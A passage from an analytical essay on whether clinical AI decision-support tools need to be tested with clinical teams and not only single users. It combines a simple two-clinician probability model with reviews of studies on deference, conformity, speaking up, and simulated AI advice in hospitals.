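| 0.25 | The doubter usually prevails | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | Each prevails equally often | 17.0% |
| 0.75 | The one who accepts usually prevails | 24.1% |

The first row roughly matches the aim of the EU's rule on biometric identification, under which either person can block a match. At *q* = 0.5 the pair does as well as one clinician alone, and above that it does worse. This holds for any *p* between 0 and 1, because the pair's rate minus the single clinician's rate is *p*(1−*p*)(2*q*−1), which is zero at *q* = 0.5 and positive above it.

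The real figure could be above or below one half. When one clinician accepts the software's advice, a colleague who doubts it may feel outnumbered. But the doubter can often point to something specific, such as the patient's failing kidneys, and a clinician who had overlooked it has little reason to keep defending the advice.

A company could estimate *p* from a reader study by looking at the scans on which the software was wrong, though there may not be many. If the software errs on 5% of 200 scans, the estimate rests on ten scans, no matter how many people read them. The study provides no evidence about *q*, because readers never have to settle a disagreement with each other.

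This doesn't yet establish premise 3, that single-user results don't reveal how other people change what happens to the advice. If *q* were the same for every product, single-user tests would still rank products correctly, and a regulator could have researchers measure *q* once and apply the formula to every product's results. Reader studies can produce the error rate used in such a formula, but human factors tests don't.

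The premise holds only if *q*, the chance that a pair who disagree end up accepting the unsafe advice, differs between products. Suppose clinicians working alone accept unsafe advice from product A 10% of the time and from product B 17% of the time. A shows only a confident recommendation, which gives a clinician who doubts it no evidence to cite, and its *q* is 0.75. B also lists the patient's details that count against its advice, and its *q* is 0.25. Pairs then accept unsafe advice 14.5% of the time with A and 9.9% with B, so a regulator relying on single-user tests would prefer the less safe product.

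The model shows only that real products could differ this much, and that single-user results would not reveal it. Finding out whether they do requires testing the same product with more than one clinician at a time, which a few experiments have begun to do.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes that the two first opinions are independent. They often won't be, since a misleading scan or a plausible explanation from the software can fool both clinicians. Suppose each still accepts unsafe advice 17% of the time, but both accept it in 10% of cases instead of 2.9%. They then disagree less often, so *q* matters less. The pair's rate is 10% at *q* = 0 and 20.5% at *q* = 0.75, compared with 2.9% and 24.1% before. The break-even point is still *q* = 0.5. Companies could check the independence assumption with data they already have, because a reader study records how often different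 readers make the same mistake on the same scan.

In the model, the two clinicians also have equal influence. Suppose instead that a junior doctor always defers to a senior one. The pair then accepts unsafe advice as often as the senior doctor would alone. If seniors accept it 10% of the time and juniors 24%, the pair's rate is 10%, which is lower than their average of 17%. Here the authority gradient protects the patient, and a single-user test with senior doctors would predict the team's result. But if the senior doctor is in a hurry and the junior one has just examined the patient, the two rates could easily be reversed, and the pair's rate would be 24%.

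A reader study that reported only the average would show 17% in both situations. The FDA suggests analysing results by the user's skill level "when relevant". A company that did so would have separate figures for junior and senior doctors, but it would still have to guess how often one defers to the other.

The model also doesn't allow a conversation to produce anything new. Two clinicians who both accepted the dose at first might notice the problem when one of them explains the reasoning aloud, so such a pair could accept unsafe advice less often than the 2.9% in the table. But having a colleague present could also make each of them less careful to begin with. If *p* rises from 0.17 to 0.30 because each expects the other to check, the pair accepts unsafe advice 19.5% of the time, even when the doubter wins three disagreements out of four (*q* = 0.25). That is worse than the 17% for one careful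 clinician alone.

Finally, the model covers only unsafe advice, but most advice from a useful product is sound. Suppose each clinician wrongly rejects sound advice 17% of the time. If either of them can block it, the pair rejects it in 31.1% of cases. So a team in which the doubter always prevails is very safe when the software is wrong, but it rejects more sound advice than a single clinician would. To beat a single clinician with both kinds of advice, the pair has to settle disagreements differently depending on whether the advice is sound. A team test would need to include both sound and unsafe advice to detect this, because a team that rejected everything would score perfectly on unsafe advice alone.

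## How hierarchy and conformity change clinical decisions

In the model of two clinicians, the result depends on how often one person accepts unsafe advice alone (*p*) and how often a pair who disagree end up following it (*q*). For sixty years, researchers have staged situations in hospitals and simulators that are relevant to both rates, mostly without any AI. Their results support premise 2, that other people affect whether advice is followed. They support premise 3 less strongly, because much of the effect seems to come from the senior person and the hospital rather than from anything a company sells.

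### Deference to rank

Deference to rank means following someone's instructions because of their position. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the best-known clinical experiment on it. Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man calling himself Dr Smith telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. None of them had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. The hospital didn't allow telephone orders for medication, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

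Of the 22 nurses, 21 started to give the drug, which was really a sugar pill, before a hidden observer stopped them. According to interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 had not noticed the overdose. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Strictly speaking, only the nurses who noticed were deferring to the doctor. The others failed to check the dose, an error that a single-user test could have caught.

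In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses with a similar order, and only two prepared to give the overdose, compared with 21 of 22 in the earlier study. This time the caller used the name of a real physician, the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they could consult colleagues. The difference is far too large to be chance, but all three conditions changed at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. For regulators, the two studies are a warning that results can depend on the test conditions. One company could test nurses with an unfamiliar drug and nobody to ask, another could use a familiar drug with a colleague nearby, and both could fairly call their tests realistic.

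Hofling's group also described the situation to 33 student and graduate nurses at another hospital, and all but two said they would refuse. These were different people from the nurses in the experiment, most were students, and they had nothing at stake, so the size of the gap between the two groups means little. Still, a company shouldn't rely on interviews to find out whether nurses would challenge a doctor over its software.

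AI advice could strengthen deference if the software's recommendation matches the doctor's order. It could also weaken deference by giving the nurse a warning to cite, for example that the dose is too high. But Hofling's nurses already had a printed warning on the box, and about half of those who complied had noticed the overdose. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug well enough to judge the dose themselves. If that is why they complied less often, clinicians will defer most to advice they cannot judge for themselves, which includes much AI advice.

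Both experiments tested nurses individually. *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017) tested whole teams. The study filmed 48 teams from several professions treating a simulated infant with an unstable, abnormally fast heart rhythm. Partway through, a confederate playing a senior physician came in and ordered a heart drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half of the teams (24) followed the order, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

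Teams that challenged the order poorly were more likely to follow it, and teams complied more often when the confederate's manner was more hierarchical. Compliance also differed between study sites. So a wrong order can get past several professionals, any of whom could have objected. But the researchers didn't give the same order to clinicians working alone, so we can't tell from their result whether a team is better or worse than one person.

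### Conformity to a majority

Conformity means changing what you say or do to match a group, without being ordered to. It can affect how people report even simple clinical facts. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which group influence led people to misreport a patient's vital signs.

A group can also help someone resist an order. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total. Overall, 43.6% continued to the maximum of 450 volts, but the rate varied widely between versions. Eight features of the situation influenced it, including group pressure to disobey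 and how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was. The experiments took place in a laboratory rather than on a ward, but the result fits Rank and Jacobson's finding that most nurses refused when they had colleagues to consult.

AI advice can make a majority look larger than it is. In the blood-thinner case, the senior doctor and the nurse both agree with the software's dose, but they may have taken it from the screen without working it out themselves. If so, the junior doctor is disagreeing with one recommendation rather than three independent ones, and would have less reason to give way if they knew that. Software could help by recording whether colleagues reached their view before or after seeing its recommendation.

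The software's advice can also support someone who disagrees with the rest of the team. A junior doctor who thinks a dose is too high is no longer alone if the software also recommends a lower one. Experiments that present AI advice to several people together are needed to measure how much difference this support makes.

### Silence when speaking up is costly

People often know that something is wrong and don't say so, because the person they would have to contradict can make their lives unpleasant. Rank matters here as well. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, are much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or a fellow resident, according to research described by Murphy, in *To err is human. To speak up?*

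The clearest evidence that senior clinicians can influence whether juniors speak up is a randomised trial, *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014). In the trial, 55 medical students learned on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon followed an encouraging script ("Your opinion is important") with 28 students and a discouraging one ("Do what I say") with 27. The surgeon later told every student to cut without burning first. In the encouraged group, 23 students (82%) questioned the instruction and didn't cut, compared with eight (30%) in the discouraged group.

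Since the operation was otherwise identical, the script caused the difference. As a rough illustration, putting the students' results into the two-clinician model gives a *q* of about 0.18 with the encouraging surgeon and 0.70 with the discouraging one. With *p* at 0.17, the pair accepts unsafe advice 7.9% of the time in the first case and 22.7% in the second, compared with 17% for one clinician alone. So the same product could look much safer or somewhat more dangerous than in a single-user test, depending on which script the company gave its actor. The students had only just learned the technique, and experienced staff might be less sensitive to a surgeon's tone.

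This result is awkward for supporters of team tests because it doesn't support premise 3. It shows that social pressure can be large enough to matter, but the pressure came from the surgeon, who would be there whichever product the team used. The trial gives no sign that *q* differs between products.

To study what people do when they don't object, Violato and colleagues had 40 respiratory therapy students and 19 paramedic students assist, one at a time, a senior doctor played by an actor. The doctor kept failing to insert a breathing tube into a manikin while its oxygen level fell, and brushed off questions and offers of help. About three weeks earlier, the students had practised speaking up for a patient's safety during a critical incident in instructor-led training exercises. All of them realised that the patient was in danger, but 21 of the 59 never challenged the doctor directly.

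Almost all of the 21 said something. On average they made four suggestions or asked four questions, and read the oxygen level aloud five times. Students who did challenge the doctor averaged three of each. One student who never challenged the doctor said that the tube looked "the wrong way" round. The eight obstetrics residents in *Facing hierarchy*, whose supervisor made a dangerous decision in a simulated birth, behaved similarly. Some only reported clinical information, and others arranged the facts to try to change the supervisor's mind.

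This matters when scoring a team test, because a nurse who reads out a worrying number has spoken but hasn't told the doctor to stop. Clinical software gives staff more information to read out. In the sepsis case, the nurse who suspects heart failure can report the flag accurately, and even add that the patient is breathless, without saying that the flag is wrong. She would find it harder to avoid saying so if the interface prompted her to record whether she agreed with the flag and showed the doctor her answer.

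Violato and colleagues also found that students challenged the doctor more often when an actor played the patient's distressed sister, who questioned both the student and the doctor. With her there, 25 of 29 students challenged the doctor, compared with 13 of 30 without her. The researchers had expected her to distract the students and make challenges rarer. The difference was clear among the respiratory therapy students (17 of 20 against 6 of 20) but too small to be sure of among the paramedics. Perhaps her questions gave the students a reason to act, or it was harder to stand by in front of her. Adding one person with no medical rank was another small change to a test that had a large effect on its result.

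### Whether training makes people speak up

If a short course reliably taught staff to speak up, hospitals could deal with the problem themselves and regulators would have less reason to test for it, but the evidence is mixed. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports a randomised experiment in which 71 practising anaesthesiologists took part in a simulated case with three problems, caused by a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. About half attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulation, and the rest attended it afterwards. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how they responded to any of the three problems.

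Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, had more success with anaesthesia residents. Those who learned specific ways of challenging a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only general training in teamwork. Violato and colleagues tried a simpler intervention, asking some of their students to write about the harm that obedience can do and how they would prevent it, but detected no effect a week later. They describe the record of such interventions as inconsistent, which seems fair.

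Making a team less hierarchical may not be enough to get trainees to question orders. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, studied anaesthesia trainees whose supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused one on religious grounds. Most of the trainees complied, and most didn't question the order even in a team set up to be less hierarchical. The case is unusual because a transfusion might have saved the patient's life, so some trainees may have agreed with the order instead of deferring to it. But it suggests that telling a team it has no hierarchy has less effect than having a surgeon ask for the trainee's opinion.

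So a company that relies on training to stop staff from staying silent should have to show that the training works. Anaesthesiologists in the workshop study said uncertainty about the issue was among the most common obstacles to speaking up, and that having a second opinion or getting help was among the most common aids. AI advice could make speaking up harder or easier, because advice that contradicts a junior doctor's doubt will probably make the doctor less certain, while advice that supports it acts as a second opinion.

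### Reliance on someone else to check

People may check less carefully when they believe someone else will do it. Stanford Health Care's *Patient Safety Lessons Learned* describes a real case in which a physician who was new to the area gave an urgent spoken order for a drug, thinking the dose was correct and assuming the nurses would make the necessary adjustment. The nurse suspected the dose was too high but was unwilling to question the order in front of others, so the physician never heard the concern. Somebody also overrode the drug cabinet, which bypassed one of its safety features.

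We can't tell from a single case, or from the simulation with the breathing tube, how often this happens. In the simulation, the actor playing the doctor was told to say "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". After hearing this, some students backed away from the bed and stopped trying, but one told the doctor, "it's my responsibility for the patient as well". Ten students challenged the doctor before or while he said the phrase. Of the 49 who heard it first, 28 went on to challenge him and 21 didn't. We can't conclude that the phrase deterred those 21, because the boldest students tended to act before the actor reached it, so those who heard it were already a more hesitant group.

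Software adds another supposed checker. In the blood-thinner case, the senior doctor may assume that the software has allowed for the patient's kidneys, and the nurse may assume that both doctors have. Everyone's *p* then rises, and the number of people at the bedside doesn't show how many checks were made. A company could counter this fairly easily by stating next to the dose that the software has not taken kidney function into account, or by asking a named person to confirm that somebody has. But clinicians can start ticking a confirmation box out of habit, and the next clinician then sees a record of a check that nobody made.

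### Fear of blame and of colleagues' contempt

Clinicians also worry about being held liable for decisions they make with AI. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on a British project in which experienced clinicians in diabetes and obstetrics held mock consultations with actors playing patients, using a prototype that looked like an AI tool. The researchers tried six designs, which varied in how much information and direction the tool gave, and each clinician used three of them. Clinicians and actors were both concerned about what happens when the clinician and the tool disagree, and all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The project team warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who take the blame for decisions that others made when designing or buying the system.

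That belief could make a clinician more likely to accept the AI's advice or more likely to reject it. A clinician who wrongly rejects the advice will have to explain why they overrode an approved device, while one who accepts bad advice will have to explain why they didn't use their own judgement. Which is worse probably depends on what the hospital records. If the software logs every override under the user's name and prompts them for a reason, but lets them accept advice with one click, agreeing is easier and less conspicuous. The consultations involved one clinician at a time, so they don't show what happens when several people could be blamed. A junior doctor might keep quiet because they reasonably think the senior doctor will answer for the dose.

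Clinicians may also worry about losing their colleagues' respect, which can happen even if they have harmed no one. Anaesthesiologists in the workshop study said that common obstacles to speaking up included expected repercussions, respect for the other person's experience and stereotypes of others on the team. AI creates new ways to lose respect. Doctors may seem unable to think independently if they defend the software's advice, old-fashioned if they reject it, and incompetent if they reject advice that turns out to be right.

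Doctors who expect to lose respect for using AI also have a reason to hide it. Suppose a senior doctor takes a dose from the software and presents it as their own judgement. The junior doctor, who has seen the same dose on the screen, now believes that the software and an experienced colleague reached it independently, and will find it much harder to object. A single-user test can't detect this problem because it includes no colleague from whom the user might hide their use of AI.

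### When colleagues catch the error

Colleagues also prevent mistakes. Half of the resuscitation teams didn't follow the wrong order, nearly two-thirds of the students with the failing doctor challenged him, and 16 of Rank and Jacobson's 18 nurses refused. There is also a mathematical reason to expect groups to do well, which the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. Suppose three clinicians judge a recommendation separately, each accepts unsafe advice with probability *p*, and the majority decides. The majority accepts the advice if at least two of them do, which has a probability of:

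3*p*²(1−*p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 0.17, this comes to 7.7%, less than half the rate for one clinician. With five clinicians it falls to 3.7%. The clinicians don't need exceptional skill or courage for this to work, as long as they form their opinions separately and are right more often than not.

The second condition is hard to meet with AI advice. If each reader's chance of being wrong, *p*, is 0.5, a majority vote does no better than an individual, and if *p* is higher, it does worse. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, when the supposed AI made a wrong suggestion, inexperienced readers were wrong on 80.2% of mammograms and very experienced readers on 54.5%. Assuming that all the mammograms are equally hard and that readers make mistakes independently, a vote among three inexperienced readers would be wrong 89.8% of the time, and a vote among three very experienced readers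 56.7% of the time. Voting therefore increases errors when wrong advice is persuasive enough to mislead most clinicians, and helps only when most of them would have rejected it on their own.

A team that discusses a case can do better than one that votes, because one person who notices the problem can convince the others. If whoever saw the error always spoke up and prevailed, the three inexperienced readers would go wrong only when all of them were fooled, which would happen 51.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% under a vote. For the very experienced readers, the figure would fall from 56.7% to 16.2%. This calculation overstates what real teams could achieve and ignores the sound advice that such a team would wrongly reject. But it shows that whether a lone doubter speaks up matters a great deal when the software's mistake is convincing.

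AI may also make team conversations less informative. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that people who work in teams with AI tend to keep their exchanges brief and task-focused, leaving out the detail that makes human teams effective. The study they rely on measured creative work under time pressure, so it may not apply to a ward round. If it does, colleagues would be less likely to mention a fact that reveals a bad recommendation.

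We should expect colleagues to catch errors when they have formed their own view first, when the doubter can point to something the others can check quickly, and when the senior person has made it safe to interrupt. We should expect them to go along with the advice when everyone started from the same screen, the patient is deteriorating, and the only argument against the advice is a feeling that it's wrong. The blood-thinner case could go either way. The junior doctor has a good argument, since a blood test will show how well the kidneys are working, but the senior doctor has already moved on to the next bed.

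A company can decide whether its software shows the kidney result next to the recommended dose, and whether the software prompts doctors for their own view before showing its recommendation, even though the company can't choose the senior doctor. If design choices like these change how often the doubter prevails, *q* will differ between products used on the same ward, as premise 3 requires.

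## Experiments with AI advice given to more than one clinician

Only a few experiments have combined AI advice with team dynamics, since most studies of rank and silence didn't involve AI and most studies of AI advice tested clinicians without colleagues. These few support premise 2, because colleagues changed what happened to the advice, but the one that measured pressure to accept unsafe advice found a small effect with a wide margin of error. They offer only hints about premise 3, mainly that the way a tool displays its information may affect who in the team speaks.

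### Pressure to accept unsafe advice

In the blood-thinner case, colleagues who agree with the software make its advice harder to reject. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, created a similar situation in a simulated intensive care ward in London. Each of 38 intensive care physicians saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The patient was a manikin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a member of the research team played the bedside nurse. The AI was fictional. The researchers wrote its recommendations and told the physicians that it had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

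In each trial the physician assessed the patient and chose hourly doses of fluids and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw the AI's recommended doses and could revise their own. They said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion both before and after seeing the AI's doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Four of the six AI recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One of the unsafe ones was a steep increase in the vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

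The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The 17% of unsafe recommendations they didn't stop is the value of *p* in the main example of the two-clinician model.) The study's abstract gives only a higher figure for unsafe advice, 92%, which also counts cases where physicians let the advice stand but asked for a senior opinion. The abstract compares this with the 29% for safe advice, which leaves out requests for help, so the fair comparison is 83% with 29%.

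The 92% figure also depends on the assumption that a senior doctor would have rejected the advice. The researchers recorded requests for a senior doctor, but none was actually consulted. Physicians asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice, and juniors asked much more often than seniors (70% against 28%). So the experiment left out a conversation that many of these doctors wanted and that matters most for premise 2. If the absent seniors had rejected unsafe advice as often as the seniors who took part, about 83% of the time, the 92% would fall only to about 90%. But a senior doctor who hears about the case from a junior inclined to accept the dose may judge it differently from one who has just examined the patient.

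In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted advice that they had just said they would stop. None switched from accepting the advice to stopping it.

Two of the 38 physicians (5.3%) gave way to the nurse's script. Festor and colleagues give a confidence interval of 87% to 103% for the share who held firm. The upper limit exceeds 100% because the usual approximation is inaccurate when nearly everyone answers alike. An exact 95% interval for the share who gave way is 0.6% to 17.7%, so the script might sway almost no physicians or more than one in six.

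The denominator of 38 is also slightly too large, because it includes physicians who had already accepted the advice and so couldn't be talked into it. If 32 of the 38 rejected it at first, which would match the overall rate, then 6.3% gave way (exact confidence interval 0.8% to 20.8%). Juniors may be easier to sway, but the fact that both physicians who gave way were junior is weak evidence for it. About 17 of the 38 were junior, so this would happen about one time in five even if rank made no difference.

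If 17% of physicians accept unsafe advice when nobody argues for it, a nurse who argues for it would raise that to about 22%. That is a real increase in risk, but much smaller than the effects in some of the experiments on rank. There are several reasons to think that pressure on a ward could do more:

- The pressure came from a nurse, who ranks below a physician in most hospitals, and not from a senior doctor. In the resuscitation study by Delaloye and colleagues, a senior physician's wrong order got past half of the teams.
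- The physicians had no time pressure. The researchers allowed about seven minutes a case and let the physicians take longer.
- The unsafe doses were extreme, so a physician who doubted them had strong grounds. A less obvious mistake would leave more room for persuasion.
- The physicians had already stated their decision before the nurse argued with them, and people don't like to back down. On a ward, a colleague often gives an opinion first.

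However, few real nurses would argue three times for the dose an AI recommended after a physician had refused it. The experiment also had no comparison group in which someone only asked the physicians whether they were sure, so we can't tell whether the nurse's arguments persuaded the two juniors or whether they gave in to repeated questioning.

Festor and colleagues suspect that a short briefing on the points the nurse raised (the technology's benefits and limits, and the legal position) would have prevented the two changes of mind. They didn't test this, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training on AI. Festor and colleagues also suggest that juniors might need access to senior advice when using some of these tools. That seems sensible, but the experiment can't show that it works because no senior ever answered.

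Physicians also changed their own prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's doses. They changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. So a physician can reject the AI's dose and still be influenced by it, which a count of accepted and rejected advice doesn't show.

The other result comes from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but no more often at its explanations or at the patient's chart. This weakens the idea that showing evidence next to a recommendation would help a physician who doubts it persuade colleagues, since the evidence helps only if somebody reads it. But the doses were so extreme that the physicians may not have needed the evidence.

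Time pressure is fairly easy to add to an experiment. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied trauma resuscitation (emergency treatment for serious injuries) in children. They recruited 35 qualified staff, including surgeons and emergency and critical care physicians, from six US health systems. Participants listened to a report on each of 12 patients, which lasted 91 seconds on average, and then had 30 seconds to finish deciding on treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI gave each participant 12 recommendations, three of which were wrong. Participants still made more correct decisions with the AI's summary and recommendations than with no AI. The summary alone brought no clear benefit.

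Trauma resuscitation is teamwork, but every participant in this experiment decided alone, online. At the hospital that supplied the cases, a surgeon and an emergency physician lead each resuscitation together. Some participants liked having the AI's recommendations as a check on their own decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them. If the two leaders of a real resuscitation disagreed in this way, they would have to resolve it in seconds while treating a bleeding child, and we can't predict from a single-user test how they would do that.

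### Who speaks and who gets called

A tool can also change a team when its advice is right. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) studied 14 pairs of one anaesthetist and one anaesthetic nurse at a German teaching hospital. Each pair cared for a manikin during a simulated operation to remove an appendix. Two minutes in, the patient began to develop malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to some anaesthetic drugs in people with a particular genetic defect. It can become life-threatening within minutes, and its early signs fit several other conditions. The pair had to recognise it, stop the anaesthetic gas causing it and order the drug dantrolene.

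The researchers randomly assigned seven pairs to work with a prototype named Cassandra and seven to work without it. Cassandra runs on a large touchscreen above the patient, where both members of the pair can see it. The pair enters a suspected diagnosis, and the screen shows a box for each typical symptom, colored green if the patient has it. The screen also lists six alternative diagnoses below the boxes, in order of probability. In the experiment, a researcher in a control room updated the screen by hand.

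The pairs with Cassandra took 545 seconds on average to settle on the diagnosis, compared with 519 for the pairs without it. This is weak evidence that the tool made no difference to speed, because there were few pairs and their times varied widely. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about four minutes faster with the tool to five minutes slower.

The conversations differed much more clearly. Without the tool, the anaesthetist usually telephoned a senior physician and used the call to justify a diagnosis. In five of six such pairs, the anaesthetist had already decided, and the call changed nothing. The nurse heard only the anaesthetist's side of the call and took no part in it. These nurses tended to give an opinion only when the anaesthetist asked.

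Most of the pairs with Cassandra consulted the screen first and went through the symptoms together. In one pair, the nurse entered the diagnosis and read out the symptoms while the anaesthetist prepared an infusion. These pairs called the senior physician later, mainly to report what they had found and ask for more staff. The nurses also reported a lower workload, scoring 7.7 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 10.7 for nurses without the tool. The anaesthetists' scores differed less, and that difference could be due to chance.

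If Wolf and colleagues had tested anaesthetists alone, they could have measured the time to diagnosis and might well have concluded that the tool changed little. They would have missed that nurses took a larger part. They could have recorded the later call to the senior physician if they had provided a telephone and someone to answer it, but that would already have been partly a team test. A lone anaesthetist would also have had to operate the screen while treating the patient, so even the results on speed might have been different.

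Some of the changes were improvements. All the pairs with Cassandra ordered a blood gas analysis, which makes the diagnosis more reliable, while some of the other pairs didn't. The pairs with Cassandra also discussed more alternatives. A tool that brings nurses into the discussion could help a patient whose nurse suspects heart failure but mentions only the sepsis flag. A company with such a product might itself want a team test, because a single-user test wouldn't show one of the product's main benefits.

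However, the pairs with Cassandra were slower to take precautions such as turning off the anaesthetic gas, apparently because they were concentrating on getting the diagnosis right. Yet turning off the gas and switching to another anaesthetic would have done little harm if the diagnosis had been wrong. Their later call to the senior physician probably did no harm here, since the early calls rarely changed a decision. A late call could do harm if a pair had settled on the wrong diagnosis and the senior physician was the person most likely to notice.

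The experiment can't show how a team handles bad advice, because the screen supported the correct diagnosis. In one pair, the anaesthetist hesitated between malignant hyperthermia and sepsis, and the nurse counted the green boxes aloud until the anaesthetist agreed on malignant hyperthermia. The nurse spoke up successfully, but if the boxes had been wrong, the same argument would have led the pair to the wrong treatment.

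Students in Finland reacted to AI in almost the opposite way. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026), eight teams of final-year medical students worked through 18 simulated trauma tasks in early 2025. Four teams, chosen at random, had a laptop with ChatGPT-4o mini, a small model that is now out of date. Instructors rated each team's collaboration from 1 to 5. All four teams without the laptop scored 5, and the teams with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. Students with the laptop often read the answer in silence or accepted it without much discussion. The instructors could see which teams had the laptop, and they used their own rating scale. With only eight teams, the difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.08). But the result agrees with the research that Shaikh and Eppich rely on, in which people working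 with AI exchanged less information.

Teams without the chatbot answered correctly 93% of the time and teams with it 83% of the time, a gap that could also be chance (p = 0.06). However, on each of the 18 tasks, the four teams with the chatbot were either all right or all wrong, which may matter more than the ratings. They all failed three tasks, including one about when to open the chest after inserting a drain, which every team without the chatbot got right. All four correctly named the structures in each compartment of the lower leg, a task that half of the other teams failed.

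This is what we would expect if the teams were passing on the chatbot's answers, but the researchers kept no record of the questions or replies, so nobody can check. The students typed in Finnish, and the chatbot made several factual mistakes. If sharing software does lead teams to make the same mistakes, a second opinion from a team using the same software is worth less than it appears.

The design of the tools may explain why one made a team talk more and the other made teams talk less. Cassandra prompts the team for its own suspicion, shows both people the reasons for and against it, and leaves some boxes for them to fill in. A chatbot on a laptop gives an answer in prose, which one person can read before anyone else has formed a view. If so, a company can influence how a team uses advice through the design of its product, as premise 3 requires. But other explanations are possible, because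 one experiment used experienced staff of different ranks facing a single crisis, and the other used students of equal rank answering a series of questions.

A better test would give similar teams the same advice through two different displays. Wolf and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial by Rajashekar and colleagues that came close to this. In a full-scale simulation, it compared two versions of a tool for assessing the risk of bleeding in the upper gut, one with a chat interface and one without. The tool affected how the teams worked, though some members said in interviews that they had been too busy assessing the patient to use it. Testing premise 3 would also require planting wrong advice and counting how often teams followed it with each version.

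### A machine's reading as support for a doubter

A team member with doubts may find it easier to object when they can point to a machine's reading, because the objection seems less personal. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 45 four-person teams of intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. Each team treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition such as a heart attack or septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and all 180 participants had used it for at least six months. It controls breathing and displays measurements but doesn't recommend a diagnosis, so it isn't decision support in the usual sense.

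The researchers coded 9,850 actions on video and analysed which actions directly followed which. They expressed each result as a *z*-score, where a value above 1.96 means that one action followed another more often than chance would explain, and a value below −1.96 means less often. They also split the teams into a better and a worse half by how well each team treated the patient.

| What someone did first | What came next | *z*, better teams | *z*, worse teams |
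|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator | Someone voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulted the ventilator | Someone proposed a new diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Asked a colleague | Someone voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Asked a colleague | Someone proposed a new diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

In the better teams, people often voiced doubts right after consulting the ventilator. In Bienefeld and colleagues' example, someone rejects a colleague's diagnosis and points to ventilator readings showing that the patient's breaths are far too shallow. The difference between better and worse teams in voicing doubts is probably real, but a rough calculation suggests that the gap in proposing a diagnosis, between 3.01 and 1.55, could easily be chance.

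These results don't show that the ventilator caused anyone to speak up, because good teams may be better both at reading machines and at challenging one another. Over the whole scenario, the better teams didn't voice significantly more doubts than the worse ones (5.7 compared with 4.7 per 20 minutes), so the machine may have affected when people objected more than how often. The negative scores for asking a colleague are less alarming than they look, because people naturally follow a question with an answer or another question rather than an objection.

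Bienefeld and colleagues themselves worry that staff could come to hide behind the technology, so that doubts without a reading to support them are overlooked. The nurse with the breathless patient has such a doubt, because the software supports a diagnosis of sepsis and she has only her own judgement that it is heart failure. A team used to objections backed by a machine could give hers even less weight than before.

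*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports online experiments in which 348 people made predictions, such as whether a person earned over $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants first guessed alone and then saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each of which was right 70% of the time. When the models largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Participants had no human colleagues with them, and nobody's career depended on the answer. Still, the findings suggest that a product that displayed a credible alternative to its own advice might help a junior doctor resist that advice.

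### Whether two people rely on automation less than one

A second clinician may not catch AI errors that the first one misses. In an aviation study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that automated devices failed to report, and to follow the devices' wrong instructions even when other information contradicted them.

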